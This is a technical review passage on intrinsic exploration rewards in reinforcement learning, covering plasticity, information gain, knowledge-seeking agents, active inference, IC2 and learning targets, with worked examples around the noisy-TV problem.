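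Hadi also describes two small experiments from the talk, in which agents learned to choose between two slot machines. Plasticity fell as their choices became more random, reaching zero when the choices were fully random. Agents that began with optimistic estimates of the payouts had more empowerment, because they tried both machines instead of settling on one. According to Abel, useful exploration needs both plasticity and empowerment, because an agent must cause varied results and then respond to them.

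### A Bellman equation for plasticity

A Bellman equation defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Researchers already had such equations for empowerment. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, derive one for plasticity:

V(s, a) = max E[log₂ (π(a′ | s, a, s′) ÷ q(a′ | s, a)) + γV(s′, a′)]

Here the agent took action a in state s and reached a new state s′, where its policy π chooses the next action, a′. The probability q is how likely a′ was before the agent saw s′, so the reward is large when the new state strongly affects what the agent does. Lucas and Precup prove that the equation has a single solution, that repeated calculation will reach it, and that there is always a deterministic optimal policy.

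An agent with a deterministic policy has no empowerment as Abel and colleagues measure it. Its observations fully determine its actions, so the actions add nothing to a prediction based on those observations. In their first experiment, set in a world with two states and two actions, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment.

In another experiment, one bridge led to a room where every action moved the agent to a random cell, and another led to a room where actions had predictable results. The agent headed for the random room. This is the noisy-TV problem again, because constant randomness keeps giving the agent new signals to respond to. In the room of devices, the same reward would keep an agent at the TV, where it would earn 1 bit per step by choosing which button to press next based on each picture.

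Lucas and Precup call their work preliminary. Their equation uses only the latest state and action, whereas directed information uses the whole history, and they found policies with equal value but different total plasticity. They are motivated by Abel and colleagues' suggestion that an agent that keeps learning needs enough of both plasticity and empowerment, and they don't propose maximising plasticity alone. A combined reward would still have to distinguish observations worth responding to from random ones, and the directed information from observations to actions doesn't do this.

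## Information gain: rewarding changes in belief about hidden variables

Information gain rewards an agent only for the expected change in its beliefs about a hidden variable, W. An improbable observation adds no reward unless it is informative about W, so what the agent seeks out depends on which variable the designer picks.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) traces information gain to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley, which became a foundation of Bayesian experimental design. An experimenter who can afford only one of two experiments can calculate the expected information gain of each beforehand and run the one with the higher value. An agent choosing its next action faces the same problem at every step.

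### Three formulas for one quantity

Suppose an agent is considering an action a. Its present belief about W is p(w), its forecast of the observation is p(o | a), and its posterior after seeing o would be p(w | o, a). All of these also depend on the history, which the formulas leave out. The information gain is the expected KL divergence from the present belief to the posterior:

G(a) = Σ p(o | a) Σ p(w | o, a) log₂ [p(w | o, a) ÷ p(w)]

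The outer sum runs over observations and the inner one over the values of W. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference between two logarithms, so the formula splits into two parts. The part with log p(w | o, a) is minus the average entropy of the posterior. The other part simplifies because the posteriors, averaged over everything the agent might see, equal its present belief. That part is therefore the entropy of the present belief, and

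G(a) = H(W) − H(W | O, a)

The gain is thus also the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's belief.

Bayes' rule leads to a third formula. It implies that p(w | o, a) ÷ p(w) equals p(o | a, w) ÷ p(o | a). Putting this ratio into the first formula and splitting the logarithm again gives

G(a) = H(O | a) − Σ p(w) H(O | a, w)

The first term, the predictive entropy, measures how unpredictable the observation is once the agent has chosen its action. The second, the expected noise entropy, measures how much noise the agent expects from that action. Averaging G(a) over the agent's actions gives I(O; W | A), the learning part of the identity. The derivation treats actions as interventions, so it assumes that choosing an action does not itself change the belief about W.

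The third formula is often the most practical because it needs only forecasts. The other two require an agent to compute a new posterior for every observation it might make. Caron and colleagues point out that the third formula therefore suits an agent that plans ahead.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) defines another version as the average KL divergence from the agent's combined forecast to the forecast it would make if it knew W. If every possible value of W leads to the same forecast, the agent has nothing to learn, even if that forecast is uncertain. Methods that measure disagreement between neural networks approximate this version.

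### A sensor that is sometimes wrong

Suppose a hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent reads it with a sensor that is wrong one time in ten. The first reading gains 0.531 bits and leaves the agent 90% sure of the bit. The second gains an expected 0.211 bits. These gains are the same as those for the misfiring second lamp.

The sensor will repeat its first reading with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the second reading has a predictive entropy of 0.680 bits, of which 0.469 bits are noise. The table breaks down the average gain.

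| Second reading | Probability | Belief in the likelier value | Fall in entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | 0.82 | 98.8% | 0.374 bits | 0.096 bits |
| Different from the first | 0.18 | 50% | −0.531 bits | 0.737 bits |
| Average | | | 0.211 bits | 0.211 bits |

If a second reading contradicts the first, the agent becomes less certain, and the entropy of its belief rises from 0.469 bits back to 1 bit. The agent has still learned something, because its earlier confidence rested on a single reading that now looks doubtful. A single observation can raise the entropy, although the expected change is never positive.

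A designer could reward either the fall in entropy, which would penalise the contradictory reading, or the KL divergence, which would give that reading the largest reward. The choice makes no difference for an agent that maximises its expected return, because the two rewards have the same average for every action.

The expected gains from all of this sensor's readings can't add up to more than 1 bit, because the agent started with 1 bit of uncertainty. The first three readings contribute 0.531, 0.211 and 0.120 bits.

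### A coin of unknown bias

A coin of unknown bias stays noisy however much the agent learns about it. Suppose the agent considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The noise entropy averages 0.721 bits over the possible biases, so the expected information gain about the bias is 0.279 bits.

If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second is ⅔, and the predictive entropy falls to 0.918 bits. The expected noise is still 0.721 bits, so the information gain is 0.197 bits. The average gain is 0.153 bits on the third toss and only 0.007 on the hundredth. The average predictive entropy of the hundredth toss is 0.728 bits, so a surprise reward loses about a quarter of its value over the hundred tosses, while the information gain shrinks by a factor of about 40.

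The total gain has no upper limit in this case, because the agent can always learn the bias to another decimal place, but it grows slowly. A hundred tosses yield about 2.7 bits, and each further doubling adds about half a bit.

The agent already knows that the TV in the room is a source of noise, so watching it gives no reward, even the first time. Once the agent has opened the box and tested the second lamp, no device gives any reward, so the agent has no reason to choose the TV over the others.

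If the agent didn't know how often each picture appeared, the TV would attract it for a while. An agent that considered every set of frequencies equally likely would gain 0.52 bits from the first look and 0.47 from the second. With a thousand pictures, it would gain 0.61 bits from the first look and almost exactly as much from the second, because seeing one picture reveals little about the other 999. The TV would stop attracting the agent only after the agent had watched long enough to learn the frequencies, which could take thousands of looks.

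Caron and colleagues prove that the information gain reward fades in a broad class of continuous worlds, where the next state is an unknown function of the present state and action, plus Gaussian noise. The proof requires a prior that gives some probability to functions close to the true one, and data that distinguish the true function from the alternatives. The agent's posterior then converges on the true function, and the information gain goes to zero. If a designer has added the gain to a task reward, only the task reward eventually remains.

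How fast the reward fades depends on how hard the world is to learn. For one common kind of model, the guaranteed rate is

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where n is the number of observations, d is the number of dimensions of the state and action together, and α measures how smooth the function is. With d = 2 and α = 2, a thousand times more data cuts this bound to a tenth. With d = 10 and the same smoothness, a thousand times more data doesn't even cut it to a third. An agent that chooses its data well may do better, because the rate applies to data gathered passively.

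### Agents that want only knowledge

Some researchers have asked how an agent with unlimited computing power would behave if knowledge were its only goal. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed the first such agent and called it completely autonomous because it needs no teacher to provide rewards.

A knowledge-seeking agent forecasts its environment as the earlier AIXI agent does, but replaces the task reward with a reward for knowledge. AIXI is an ideal reinforcement learning agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected task reward. It makes its forecasts using Solomonoff induction, an older method that predicts a sequence by considering every computable process that could have produced it, with more weight on those that have shorter programs.

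*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes three versions, each named after the formula for its expected reward. The table gives each version's expected reward for one look or press in the room.

| Agent | Reward for an observation | TV | Sealed box, unopened | First lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Minus its probability | −0.125 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Shannon | Minus the logarithm of its probability | 3 | 1 | 0 |
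| Kullback-Leibler | Change from the present belief to the posterior | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The Square and Shannon agents earn more from improbable observations, so both prefer the TV. The Kullback-Leibler agent opens the box.

Like other agents rewarded for surprise, the Shannon agent explores well in deterministic worlds, where all the predictive entropy is information gain. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites proofs that both the Shannon agent and the Kullback-Leibler agent come to behave optimally by their own measures in every deterministic computable world.

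The possibility that the interaction will end can mislead the Shannon agent, even if each action can produce only one observation in a given world. Leike and Hutter give an example with two possible worlds and two actions. The first action ends the interaction nine times in ten, and otherwise produces a 0 in one world and a 1 in the other. The second ends it half the time, and otherwise produces a 0 in both worlds. With the raw probabilities, the first action has an entropy of 0.432 bits and the second 0.5 bits, so the agent picks the second and learns nothing. Rescaling the observation probabilities to sum to 1 fixes this, giving the first action 1 bit and the second 0.

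### What the Kullback-Leibler agent is sure to learn

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) introduced the Kullback-Leibler agent for worlds with randomness and proved that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take. The result is strong because an ordinary Bayesian agent is guaranteed to learn only the consequences of its own policy. If such an agent never opens a door, for example, it may stay wrong about what is behind it.

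The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The true environment is one of a countable list, and the agent's prior gives each environment on the list a probability above zero.
- The agent calculates its posterior and its best policy exactly.
- The total gain it can expect is finite. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that either discounting or a prior with finite entropy ensures this.

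With a prior based on Solomonoff's, the list of possible environments can include every computable environment, even random ones. The agent then has to discount future information gain, because the prior's entropy is infinite.

The argument is simplest when the prior has finite entropy. Expected gains are never negative and their sum can't exceed the prior's entropy, so the gain still available must shrink towards zero. The agent always follows the most informative policy it can find, so once that policy's expected gain is close to zero, every other policy's is too. If the agent were still badly wrong about an available course of action, trying it would be informative, and the agent would have done so.

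*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) uses the same limit on total gain to study an agent that pursues a task but sometimes explores. The probability of exploring depends on the expected information gain and falls to zero over time.

Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, since a trap with nothing to learn would stop it from gaining knowledge elsewhere. But the agent can avoid only the traps it has reason to expect. If it falls into one without warning, it may never learn about the world outside, and the theorem covers only what the agent could still find out from where it is.

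The first assumption is the hardest for a real system to meet. The list of all computable environments is too large to search, and an agent that uses a shorter list might leave out the true environment. The agent could then become certain of a wrong model and stop exploring.

A knowledge-seeking agent can also be part of an agent with a task, where information gain is only a way to find more reward. AIXI sometimes explores too little to find the best behaviour, because exploring gives up reward now for a later benefit. Lattimore's BayesExp agent switches to the Kullback-Leibler agent's policy whenever the expected information gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, and otherwise pursues the task. Under suitable discounting, its average shortfall from the best possible return goes to zero in every computable environment.

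### Hooked on noise

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) implements these agents in a web browser. It replaces the set of all computable environments with small grid worlds, and unlimited computation with approximate planning. The main test world is a 10 × 10 maze in which one tile holds a dispenser that gives a reward 75% of the time.

In a demonstration called "Hooked on noise", the Shannon and Square agents found a source of randomness and stopped exploring, while the Kullback-Leibler agent explored normally. The difference between the agents' results also depended on how they modelled the maze. When the model treated every tile as a separate unknown, the Kullback-Leibler agent explored far more than the other two. It had visited every reachable tile well before step 200 but was still exploring at step 200, because it could still refine its estimates of which tiles held a dispenser.

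However, the Square and Shannon agents collected more task reward in the maze than a Bayesian agent that was trying to maximise it, and Aslanides had no good explanation. The reason may be that the dispenser's output is random, so an agent attracted to noise would tend to stay there and collect rewards by accident. If so, the result depends on where the designer put the randomness and is weak evidence for the value of seeking entropy.

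### How close a computer can get

Leike and Hutter asked whether a computer could even approximate the ideal agents. Solomonoff's prior is not computable, because a program can't always determine whether another program will ever produce more output. Some uncomputable quantities are "limit computable", meaning a program can keep revising its answer and eventually get as close as one likes to the right one, although nobody can tell when it is close enough.

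For agents that plan up to a fixed final step, Leike and Hutter prove that the expected totals of entropy and of information gain are both limit computable, as is a policy that comes within any chosen margin of the best total. For an exactly optimal policy, their proof gives a weaker result, placing it one level higher in the standard ranking of uncomputable problems. This is because when two actions have exactly equal value, a program's estimates of them may keep switching order forever, so the program never settles on one. An agent that accepts a small loss avoids this problem because it can pick either action.

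Leike and Hutter suspected that the result for exact policies couldn't be improved, but they left this open. They also built a limit-computable version of BayesExp that keeps its guarantee. The agents are still impractical, since a calculation that converges in the limit may take longer than any computer will ever run. Entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents have the same computability results, so ignoring noise does not make the ideal problem harder by this measure.

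### Planning for information

An agent can choose the action with the largest immediate gain, which makes it greedy, or it can plan for the largest total over many steps. Expected gains add up exactly. For two observations made under a fixed plan,

I(O₁, O₂; W) = I(O₁; W) + I(O₂; W | O₁)

Without discounting, the agent's expected return is therefore the total information it expects to gain about W, though this does not show that the agent with the largest total also collects the most evidence. The gains add up in this way only on average. With the unreliable sensor, for example, a first reading followed by a contradictory one moves the agent's belief by 0.531 bits and then 0.737 bits, but returns it to where it started.

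A greedy agent can miss larger gains that take several steps to reach. Suppose the coin of unknown bias is beside the agent and the sealed box is two steps away along a corridor. Tossing the coin always gives some gain, while a step along the corridor gives none, so a greedy agent tosses the coin forever. Its first three tosses give 0.629 bits in total. An agent that plans three steps ahead walks to the box and opens it, gaining 1 bit.

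Exact planning quickly becomes impractical because the agent has to consider how its beliefs might change. With only two actions and two observations at each step, there are over a million possible histories of ten steps. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber studied this problem in *Planning to be surprised* (2011), a paper on optimal Bayesian exploration cited by *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time Through Self-Invented Experiments* (2022).

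Little and Sommer (2011), in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, measured how much planning helps agents learn. The agents could see which state they were in, but had to learn how likely each action was to take them from one state to another. Little and Sommer tested them in three kinds of world. In Dense Worlds, any action could lead to any of ten states. Mazes had 36 rooms, unreliable movements and 30 transporters that sent the agent back to a base room. In 1-2-3 Worlds, the first action always led to the same state, the second to either of two and the third to any of three.

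They compared agents that acted at random, agents that took the action with the largest immediate gain, and agents that planned ten steps ahead. They also included an agent that could jump to any state, as an upper limit on learning speed.

| World | Greedy compared with random | Planning compared with greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense Worlds | No better; random was already close to the limit | No better |
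| Mazes | No better | Much better |
| 1-2-3 Worlds | Clearly better | Moderately better |

Planning helped most in the mazes, where an agent often had to cross several familiar rooms to reach something informative. It helped less in Dense Worlds, where random movement already took the agent everywhere and the agent had too little control over its position several steps ahead to carry out a plan.

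As a shortcut, the planning agents treated the gain from each action as fixed for the next ten steps, so a plan that took the same action in the same room twice counted the same gain twice. They also planned with their own incomplete map of the world. Giving them the true map improved learning only in the mazes, and by much less than planning itself had.

Little and Sommer measure gain as the expected improvement in the agent's estimates of the transition probabilities, which also differs from information about W. For the coin of unknown bias, the first toss changes the forecast for the next one from ½ to ⅔. That is a gain of 0.08 bits by their measure, while the gain in information about the bias itself is 0.28 bits. The advantage of looking ahead in a maze probably doesn't depend on the choice of measure, because the informative places are equally far away under either one.

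They also tested an older reward, based on changes in the agent's model. *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015) credits Storck and colleagues with using this kind of reward to extend Schmidhuber's idea of curiosity to random worlds. The reward for an action depends on how much the model changed the last time the agent took it, and the agent learns by trial and error which actions are rewarded. In all three kinds of world, this agent learned more slowly than one acting at random, at least at first. A past change is a poor guide to what the agent could learn next, and by the time the agent finds a rewarding action, it may have little left to learn from it.

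### Rewarding language-model agents from an exact posterior

A language model doesn't keep an explicit posterior, but the simulator used to train it can sometimes calculate one. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used such a posterior to train vision-language models, which take images as well as text and tended to answer before they had enough evidence.

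In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent lifts cups one at a time before answering where it is. Suppose the agent has lifted two cups without finding the cylinder. The cylinder is under each remaining cup with probability ½, so lifting either one would give the agent 1 bit of information and show where the cylinder is. An agent that guesses instead will be right half the time. Ordinary training rewards only the final answer, so it reinforces a lucky guess as much as an answer based on evidence.

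Sin and colleagues' method scores each action by comparing it with what an ideal teacher would do. It works in four steps:

1. The simulator lists every possible hidden answer and rules out those that contradict what the agent has seen, which gives the exact posterior.
2. The teacher values each possible answer by the logarithm of its probability of being right, with a small penalty for time.
3. It values each way of gathering evidence by looking ahead to the posteriors that might result and the answers they would allow.
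4. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would have chosen the same action.

With two cups left, lifting one scores about 0 and answering scores about −7.4, even if the answer is right. Once only one possibility is left, answering is the better choice.

The reward is therefore not information gain itself. Evidence is useful to the teacher only because it leads to better answers, so the teacher stops gathering it when the answer is clear. An agent rewarded for information gain about everything in the scene would keep lifting cups to find out what else was there. Sin and colleagues describe two related methods, CURIO and ECHO, that are closer to a reward for learning because they reward each turn of an interaction according to how much it improves a belief about a hidden variable. A third method, BED-LLM, involves no such training and instead picks the question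 with the highest expected information gain while the model is in use.

Sin and colleagues trained three models on seven kinds of game, then tested them on new versions of those games and on two other sets of tasks. The method raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model and test set, by an average of 17.1 percentage points. Training with two standard algorithms that rewarded only the final answer lowered average accuracy by 1.0 and 5.1 points. The share of attempts in which the trained agents answered with sufficient evidence rose from 8% to 51% on the first test set, from 0.4% to 12% on the second and from 36% to 74% on the third.

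After training, the agents took more steps before answering, but each step added about as much evidence as a step by the untrained model. One model went from 3.3 evidence-gathering steps per game to 8.3. Before each action, the agents also wrote down which answers they still considered possible. When the evidence was insufficient and an untrained model had listed several possible answers, it still gave a final answer on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the task. Training reduced this to between 0.1% and 2.2%.

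Another experiment suggests that it matters whether the reward applies to beliefs or actions. When Sin and colleagues rewarded one model only for stating beliefs that matched the exact posterior, its accuracy on the training games was 24.6%, compared with 24.5% without training, and it did worse than before on the other two sets of tasks. Rewarding its actions instead, with the same amount of training data, raised its accuracy on the training games to 35.3%.

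The method depends on a simulator that can list every possible answer, although the agents also improved on robot tasks where no exact posterior was available. In every task with an exact posterior, the same action in the same hidden situation always produced the same observation. A noisy TV could not have distracted these agents during training, so the results don't show whether the reward would protect them from one.

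## Which hidden variable the agent should learn about

Suppose someone in the next room tosses a fair coin every minute and leaves it on a table until the next toss. The agent can look at it once a minute. If the hidden variable is the coin's bias, which the agent already knows, looking gives it no information. If the hidden variable is the side now facing up, looking gives it 1 bit. The next toss makes that knowledge out of date, so looking again gives it another bit.

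The agent can keep gaining information from the coin indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.9, watching the coin has an expected return of 10 bits, while the sealed box and the second lamp hold only 2 bits in total. With two coins, each look would yield 2 bits, and the best policy would never open the box. The noisy TV problem therefore occurs here even though the agent's reward is information gain.

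In both cases, an observation of the coin has 1 bit of entropy that the agent's action doesn't explain. Whether that bit is noise or learning in the three-part identity depends on the choice of hidden variable. If a designer included everything that determines the observation in the hidden variable, no noise would remain, and information gain would equal the surprise reward H(O | A). Information gain therefore excludes noise only if the hidden variable leaves out the source of the randomness.

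### Lasting properties and changing states

The coin's bias is a lasting property of the world, which researchers often call a parameter, while the side facing up is part of the world's changing state. An agent can't expect to gain more information about a lasting property than that property's entropy. The information it can gain about the changing state has no such limit, because every toss creates new uncertainty.

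The long-run reward for watching a state depends on how unpredictably it changes. If someone turned the coin over with a probability of 20% each minute instead of tossing it, an agent that looked every minute would gain 0.72 bits per look. At 1%, it would gain 0.08 bits. The hands of a working clock move constantly but predictably, so the agent would gain nothing after the first look.

Requiring the hidden variable to be fixed doesn't quite solve the problem. The complete list of the coin's future results is fixed, but it contains infinitely many bits, and each look reveals one more without helping the agent predict the next. If the agent is instead learning an unknown bias, which can also contain infinitely many bits, each toss improves its forecasts of all later tosses, so there is less and less to learn.

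An agent can't ignore changing states, since someone crossing a road needs to know where the cars are now. The question is whether to reward information about these states for its own sake.

### Expected free energy

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats perception and action as one process of inference. An active inference agent favours plans with low expected free energy, G, which depends on what the agent prefers to observe and what it can find out. The hidden variable it learns about is usually the current state of the world, S.

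Let p be the agent's forecasts under a particular plan, and let pref(o) be a probability distribution that gives more weight to observations the agent prefers. If the agent can calculate its posterior exactly, then

G = E[log₂ p(s) − log₂ (p(s | o) × pref(o))]

where E is the average over the states and observations the agent expects. Splitting the second logarithm gives

G = −E[log₂ pref(o)] − E[log₂ p(s | o) − log₂ p(s)]

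The first term is small when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The second subtracts the information gain about the state, so more informative plans have a lower G. As Kiefer notes, an agent without preferences would maximise information gain.

Information gain also equals H(O) − H(O | S). Substituting this gives another common form:

G = D(p(o) ‖ pref(o)) + H(O | S)

Researchers call the first term risk and the second ambiguity. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) traces the drive for information to objectives that match a whole distribution of preferences, as the risk term does. Most objectives in reinforcement learning reward the most preferred observations, so they contain no such drive. Matching a broad distribution requires varied observations, whose entropy includes both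 information and noise. Minimising risk alone would therefore reward noise as much as information, but adding the ambiguity term cancels the reward for noise.

This protection covers only noise between the state and the observation. Suppose the agent can look at a blank wall, at the coin, or at a broken camera that shows heads or tails at random, regardless of the coin. The agent has no preference among the three possible observations (wall, heads and tails). All values are in bits, and the agent chooses the option with the lowest total.

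| What the agent looks at | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 |
| Broken camera | 0.585 | 1 | 1.585 |
| Coin | 0.585 | 0 | 0.585 |

The agent finds the camera no more attractive than the wall. Every minute it prefers the coin to both, because it sees the coin perfectly and all the randomness is in the coin itself. Blurring the view would make the coin less attractive, but even if the agent misread it one time in ten, each look would still yield 0.531 bits.

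In this example, the agent would stay at the wall instead of going to the coin if it preferred seeing the wall more than twice as strongly as seeing either side of the coin. A designer could apply the same formula to lasting properties instead of states. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) shows that other intrinsic objectives, including empowerment and knowledge seeking, can replace expected free energy while the rest of active inference stays largely intact. The theory's account of how an agent forms beliefs therefore doesn't determine what the agent should want to know.

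### Watching food come and go

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares active inference with the maximum occupancy principle in a world where both the agent's sensors and the world's state are noisy. An agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each step uses one unit of energy, a meal restores 15 units up to a maximum of 30, and the agent dies at zero. In the main version, each source has a 20% chance of switching between full and empty at every step. The agent can see whether a source is full only while standing on it. Anywhere else, its reading for that source is random, with equal chances of full and empty.

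An agent standing on a source therefore keeps gaining 0.72 bits about that source at every step. Standing there also lowers ambiguity by 1 bit. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote calculate risk from position and energy alone, so nothing offsets the penalty for random readings elsewhere.

When the active inference agent nearly always took the action it rated best, it spent 99.8% of its time at one source and survived for an average of 4,883 steps. This fits the attraction to a changing state that the agent can see clearly, but food would attract it to the same place, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

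Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set β, the weight on varied results, to zero, so the maximum occupancy agent was rewarded only for varied actions. A dead agent has no actions to choose from, so staying alive is worthwhile even without an explicit preference for it. The agent headed for food when its energy was low and roamed when it was high.

For a closer comparison, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote made the active inference agent's choices more random, until its lifespan and the variety of its actions were similar to those of the maximum occupancy agent. The two still behaved differently:

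| | Maximum occupancy | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per thousand steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time standing on a source | 26% | 41% |
| Time two or more steps from the nearest source | 42% | 22% |

With β at zero, the maximum occupancy agent has no reason to watch the coin in the next room, but a positive β would give it one. Because Mylonas and Moreno-Bote treat the agent's belief as part of its state, looking at the coin would make its next belief unpredictable and so earn it β bits every minute. They also tested an empowerment agent, which stayed near one source. This result is weak evidence about empowerment in general, because the agent looked only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away.

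The comparison also depends on the penalty for death. The active inference agent's stated preferences imply a penalty of about 1,382, but this made it behave very cautiously and almost deterministically. With no penalty, the more random versions rated being nearly dead above being well fed. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote chose a penalty of 100, which let the agent both survive and explore. They present maximum occupancy as needing no such tuning. Kiefer had earlier argued that the principle contains a hidden survival constraint. Physically, death leads to more disorder, so an agent that maximises entropy ought to seek it. The agent avoids death only because the model defines it as a state with no further choices.

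### Finding out and then stabilising

An agent could also use what it learns about a changing state to stop that state from changing. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that has lost sight of a goat. The agent would find the goat, then build a fence around it to stay certain of where it is.

Their agents use a neural network to maintain a belief about their surroundings, including things out of view. The objective is to minimise the entropy of the agent's average belief over an episode, which is a measure of how varied the visited states were. This entropy is the sum of two parts:

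H(average belief) = average H(belief) + average D(belief ‖ average belief)

The first part is the agent's uncertainty at each moment, and the second is how much its beliefs change over the episode. To minimize both, the agent has to learn the state and keep it stable.

Rhinehart and colleagues tested several rewards based on these beliefs. "Certainty" rewards low uncertainty at each moment. "Niche creation" rewards a low value for the whole sum. Their main method, IC2, penalises only the second part, the divergence from the average belief. The table shows the long-run values of these rewards for the coin, in bits per minute, and adds the option of gluing the coin down.

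| What the agent does | State information gain | Certainty | Niche creation | IC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Looks every minute | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Glues the coin down, knowing which side is up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Information gain is the only reward that makes watching the coin forever the single best choice. Niche creation favours gluing the coin in place, but without glue it would give the agent no reason to watch the coin or avoid it. IC2 gives the same reward to an agent that never looks at the coin as to one that fixes it in place, which seems to be a weakness. Rhinehart and colleagues argue that IC2's tolerance of uncertain beliefs encourages exploration and may help the agent find a broader range of conditions it can keep stable.

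They tested the rewards in simulated worlds where the agent saw only part of its surroundings. In one, particles moved around one of two rooms, and the agent could freeze any particle within view. In another, it could stop or trap a bouncing box. In a third, based on the video game *Doom*, it stood in an arena and could turn and shoot approaching monsters. Only the expert used for comparison in the *Doom* arena received a task reward, having trained on the game's score. The table gives averages over 150 attempts.

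| Reward or policy | Particles frozen | Time box captured | Monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State information gain | 0% | 57% | 0.2 |
| Certainty | 6% | 29% | 7.2 |
| Niche creation | 50% | 39% | 10.0 |
| IC2 | 95% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Niche creation plus information gain | 92% | 84% | 0 |
| Random actions | 61% | 54% | 14.2 |
| Expert with privileged information | 98% | 95% | 28.0 |

In the *Doom* arena, the agent rewarded for state information gain turned until a monster was close and then kept it in view. The monster's random movements supplied new information at every step, so killing it would have ended the reward. This behaviour matches the example of the coin in the next room. In contrast, agents trained with SMiRL, an earlier method that minimises the surprise of observations, often hid in the empty room, where they couldn't see the particles. Hiding doesn't help an agent that is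 penalised for uncertainty about the state, provided its model includes the particles it can't see.

IC2 was the only intrinsic reward that did well in all three worlds. In a larger version of the two-room world, the agent using IC2 froze 58% of the particles, compared with 27% for random actions and 67% for niche creation plus information gain. These results favour stabilising over watching, but Rhinehart and colleagues selected worlds with moving things that the agent could affect.

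Their method also uses a second hidden variable, the model's parameters, which describe lasting properties. An agent has no reason to look for particles that its model doesn't include, so the researchers trained a separate exploration policy with a reward for information about these parameters. They used the experience it gathered only to improve the model, while a different policy acts to control changing states.

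### Naming a learning target

Two equally uncertain variables can differ greatly in how much they matter. In 1966, the operations researcher Ronald Howard pointed out that losing everything on the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry the same amount of information if they are equally probable. He proposed measuring the value of information by how much reward a decision-maker would give up to have it.

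The blog post *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* applies this idea to agents that can't see everything. The value of an action's information is the return the agent can expect if it sees the results of its actions, minus the return if it never sees them. In one test, the agent starts between two possible goals. The right one is worth 1 and the wrong one −10, and a sign on the far side of a small grid shows which is right. The agent first walks away from both goals to read the sign. In another test, the agent knows where the goal is but has only a noisy reading of its own position. Every move brings a new reading, so no direction is much more informative than another and the agent can head for the goal. In these examples, the agent had to make a detour to learn a lasting fact, but it learned about its changing position as it moved.

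*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) builds this kind of selectivity into the agent's design. A complex environment may contain more information than an agent could collect in its lifetime, so the designer chooses a learning target and counts only information about that target. A good target contains few bits, but knowing it is enough for the agent to act well.

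For example, suppose an agent has 1,000 coins with unknown biases and earns a reward for each toss that lands heads. Learning every bias exactly would take infinitely many bits. If each coin is equally likely to be the best, learning which one is best takes 9.97 bits. Learning the identity of a coin picked at random from the best 100 takes only 3.32 bits. With this target, the agent might miss the best coin, but it would find a good one much sooner.

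Lu and colleagues prove a bound on this trade-off. Regret is the expected shortfall in total task reward compared with the best policy. If the agent's remaining uncertainty about the target never increases, then

regret ≤ √(I(target; environment) × ΣΓ) + regret of the target policy

The target policy is what the agent would do if it knew the target. At each step, Γ is the square of the action's expected shortfall relative to the target policy, divided by the information gained about the target. The sum runs over all steps. For actions whose information arrives later, Lu and colleagues average the information gain over several steps. A smaller target reduces the first term but may increase the second.

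This approach also handles the coin in the next room. Lu and colleagues define the environment by the probabilities of its observations, so the side now facing up is not part of it. They separate the agent's summary of its present situation from its knowledge of the environment, and count only its knowledge of the environment towards the target.

They use the noisy TV to illustrate the danger of collecting information indiscriminately, but an agent rewarded for information about lasting properties would eventually leave a random TV even without a target. A better example would be a million sealed boxes, each containing an unrelated bit. Every bit is lasting and learnable, so an agent without a target would open all the boxes.

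### Does a target smuggle in a task?

Choosing a target for its low regret requires using the task reward, so the objective isn't intrinsic in the sense used here. Lu and colleagues would probably agree, because they describe information only as a means to reward.

Someone defending targets could reply that every intrinsic objective depends on someone's choice of variables. Observation entropy depends on whether the agent observes pixels or positions, and empowerment depends on which results count. The maximum occupancy principle needs a list of available actions and a definition of death, and IC2 can stabilise only what its model represents. Even the Kullback-Leibler agent starts with a list of possible environments.

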